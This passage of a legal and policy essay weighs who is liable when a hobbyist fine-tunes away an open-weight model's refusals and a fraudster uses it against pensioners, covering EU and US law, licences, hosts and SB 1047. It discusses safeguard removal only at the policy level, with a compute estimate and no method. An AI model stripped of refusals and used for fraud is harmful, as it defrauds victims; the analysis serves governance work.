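6 × 41 billion × 10 million ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

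That is about one 1.5-millionth of the threshold. The rule is meant to identify changes that significantly affect a model's abilities or systemic risk, but it would miss this one.

A licence may give the developer another way to act against misuse. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of 500 leading models had permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which do not restrict use. Another 17.8% had custom licences with use restrictions. The hobbyist would not have breached a permissive licence by removing the refusals.

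Some of these licences try to bind later modifiers too. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes one that requires anyone sharing an altered version to pass on the same or similar restrictions. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions often disappear when people upload derivatives. Courts have barely tested these licences, and one expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warned that they can create a "false sense of security". Even a valid restriction would do little for the pensioners, since normally only the developer can enforce the licence.

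### The host

Hosts have a cheap precaution available, since they can search their own labels. American courts sometimes judge whether a precaution was reasonable with a test named after Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. If checking each of the 6,500 models cost $100, B would be $650,000. Suppose these models led to $10 million of fraud a year. If removing the worst of them prevented a fifth of that fraud, the benefit would be $2 million, and checking would clearly be worthwhile. If nearly all the fraudsters went elsewhere and removal prevented only a twentieth, the benefit would be $500,000, less than the cost.

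An American court might never reach that calculation. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims that treat them as the publisher of other people's content. Courts have not settled whether it covers model weights, but a host would argue that it does. Knowing that criminals use a service is also not enough to make its owner an accomplice. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist group's attack by failing to remove the group's supporters from their platforms.

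The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal content unless the host knows about the content and fails to act quickly. Uncensored language models are not generally illegal, so a host may keep that protection after a complaint about one. A model made to generate abuse imagery is a much clearer case of illegal content where the law bans such models.

### The developer in American courts

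To win a negligence case, the pensioners would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused their loss. They would probably fail early, because most American states do not let people recover purely financial losses from a careless stranger. If someone had used the model to disable hospital equipment and a patient had died, a negligence case could go further.

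The developer would then blame the criminal. A deliberate crime by someone else often ends a defendant's responsibility, but it may not if the crime was foreseeable. The developer would have trouble arguing that it wasn't, because researchers have published many papers on how easily people can remove safeguards. The family would still need to show what a careful developer would have done differently. They might point to OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, but it is hard to present a practice that few developers follow as the normal standard of care.

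Under American product liability law, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Courts have not settled whether a model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed to the extent that they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas the app expressed. A file of weights that anyone can alter is less like an ordinary product than a finished app is.

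Older cases about machines suggest how courts might treat missing safeguards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the altered design. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder whose guard had been removed, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of doing so.

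A model developer would rely on *Robinson*. A warning like the one discussed in *Liriano* would protect a business that accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, but it would not protect the pensioners, who never saw the model and whose attacker wanted the safeguards removed.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's product liability rules, which date from 1985, for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Member countries must write the directive into national law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

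The pensioners would probably get nothing under these rules either. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data, but not money lost to a fraudster. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will likewise be liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

If the harm were physical, the directive's open-source exclusion would matter. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research has a good claim to this exclusion, while a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service has a weaker one. The exclusion also may not cover open-weight models, because the directive's recital on it, which Interoperable Europe quotes, describes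 software "whereby the source code is openly shared", and most open-weight developers keep their training code private. It is unclear whether sharing the weights and the code for running them would be enough.

Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market becomes the manufacturer of the altered version. The directive sets no compute threshold, unlike the AI Act guidelines, so removing a model's safeguards might count as a substantial modification. But a hobbyist who gives the result away could claim the open-source exclusion. The original developer could argue that its model was not defective when released, and the victim might then be able to sue only the criminal.

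The victim's best answer would be that safeguards so easy to remove were a defect from the start. If a court agreed, the developer could not reduce its liability by pointing to the criminal's part in the harm. The developer could still argue that no known method would have made the safeguards last, since the directive generally excuses defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. That defence looks weak because researchers have documented the flaw thoroughly.

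### Reporting incidents the developer cannot see

Incident reporting laws could help the authorities notice a pattern before it emerges in a lawsuit. But the deadlines generally run from when the developer learns of an incident, and the developer may never learn of one involving a downloaded copy. The hypothetical fraud would also be far too small for California's law, which addresses catastrophic harm.

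The EU's Code of Practice deals with part of this problem. Signatories with systemic-risk models look for incidents in police reports, news coverage, social media and research, and make it easy for users and modifiers to report them. Once signatories know their model was involved, they have two to fifteen days to report the incident, depending on the harm. Tse and colleagues suggest that open developers also watch altered models on public sites and learn from abuse of similar closed models, whose providers can see the requests.

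These measures work only after somebody has noticed the misuse. The police in the pensioners' case might recover the fraudster's computer and identify the model, but they have no particular reason to tell the developer. Requiring only the developer to report misuse therefore leaves a large gap. A public reporting channel for police, hosts and victims would partly fill it. The channel should accept reports from people who don't know which model was involved, since the same method may turn up in several cases.

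### SB 1047 and responsibility for derivatives

California nearly made developers responsible for altered copies of their models. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would have required developers of very expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent the models and their derivatives from causing or materially enabling "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. The state attorney general could have sued developers that failed to take such care.

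A fine-tuned copy would have remained the original developer's responsibility unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Developers would have had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace harm caused by a derivative back to that derivative. They would also have needed to be able to shut down the copies of a model that they controlled, but not other copies.

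The bill's approach made sense because a developer can predict that someone will remove a model's refusals, and should consider this before publishing. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss resembled the precautions the bill would have encouraged. But the bill would also have made the developer responsible for new skills that someone else spent millions of dollars adding, perhaps with data the developer had never seen. The "reasonable care" standard might have protected the developer, but only after an expensive dispute about what was reasonable.

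Newsom objected mainly to SB 1047's focus on the largest models, arguing that smaller ones could be just as dangerous and that the law might give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, does not include the earlier bill's duty of care for derivatives.

### Safe harbours and stricter liability

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour that would protect American AI laboratories from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security threats. In return, the laboratories would regularly publish capable open models that had passed independent risk evaluations. The safe harbour would not protect them from lawsuits over misuse, and those lawsuits would become more important if the laboratories published more models.

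Under an early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, state-approved private bodies would have certified AI models, and the developer of a certified model would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage.

The best reason for such protection is that the present rules can punish developers for testing their models. A developer that fine-tunes its model to be dangerous as a test and records the result creates evidence that it foresaw the harm, while one that never runs the test can say it didn't know. A safe harbour could reverse this incentive by protecting only developers that test properly and publish what they find.

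Liability can also discourage useful releases, because a developer that gives its model away receives little of the benefit. Suppose releasing a model's weights would be worth $100 million to its users and $5 million to its developer, and misuse would be expected to cause $20 million in harm. Society would gain $85 million from the release, but a developer liable for all the harm would lose $15 million, so it would keep the weights private. Customers might then turn to a Chinese model whose developer is beyond the reach of American courts.

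By the same reasoning, a developer that faces no liability and expects to earn $5 million will publish a model that is worth $10 million to its users and causes $50 million of harm, because other people bear the loss. Strict liability would make the developer take that harm into account. Victims also would not have to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard in a field with few agreed standards of care. Another reason to hold the developer liable is that it knows the model best and makes the decision to publish it, which nobody can reverse.

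The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The directive would have kept the requirement of fault but made it easier for victims to get evidence and prove causation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a centre-left member of the European Parliament, argues for a new attempt. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties that usually support the Commission disagree with one another. It quotes a Green member's reply to the claim that liability hurts innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

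In the pensioners' case, strict liability would make the developer pay for a crime that it could hardly have prevented and that might have happened anyway. Strict liability is much easier to justify for a model that gives novices serious help with a biological weapon, because the developer can test for that ability and withhold the weights. But no developer could cover the losses from the worst such attack, so the threat of damages would deter it less than it should. Compulsory insurance might help if insurers could price the risk, and rules that apply before publication would also help.

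### Whether a passed review should be a defence

A safe harbour could depend on a government review. American courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence that a company was careful, but not as a complete defence. Medical devices are a partial exception. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full federal approval of a device blocked most injury claims under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had held that a lighter form of clearance generally did not. The lighter review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full approval.

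Government testing of AI models is closer to the lighter process. For example, UK AISI and CAISI's hacking tests of Kimi K3 had no pass mark and would give a court no evidence of whether the model would help someone deceive a pensioner. The European directive supports a complete defence even less, because it excuses a defect only if the product had to have it to comply with the law.

The argument for giving a review some legal weight is that companies would have a reason to submit their models and cooperate fully. But if passing the review gave complete immunity from lawsuits, developers would look for the easiest test, and officials would come under pressure to pass models. Victims would bear the losses from anything the reviewers missed.

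A narrower defence would be more reasonable. A good result could count as evidence that the developer took care over the risks the reviewers tested, provided they had examined modified versions and the developer had hidden nothing. It would not protect someone who later modified the model to add dangerous skills, or a host that ignored a specific warning. Courts and victims would also need to see the criteria and the results. The current American framework is secret and excludes open models, so their developers can't use it to get even this limited protection.
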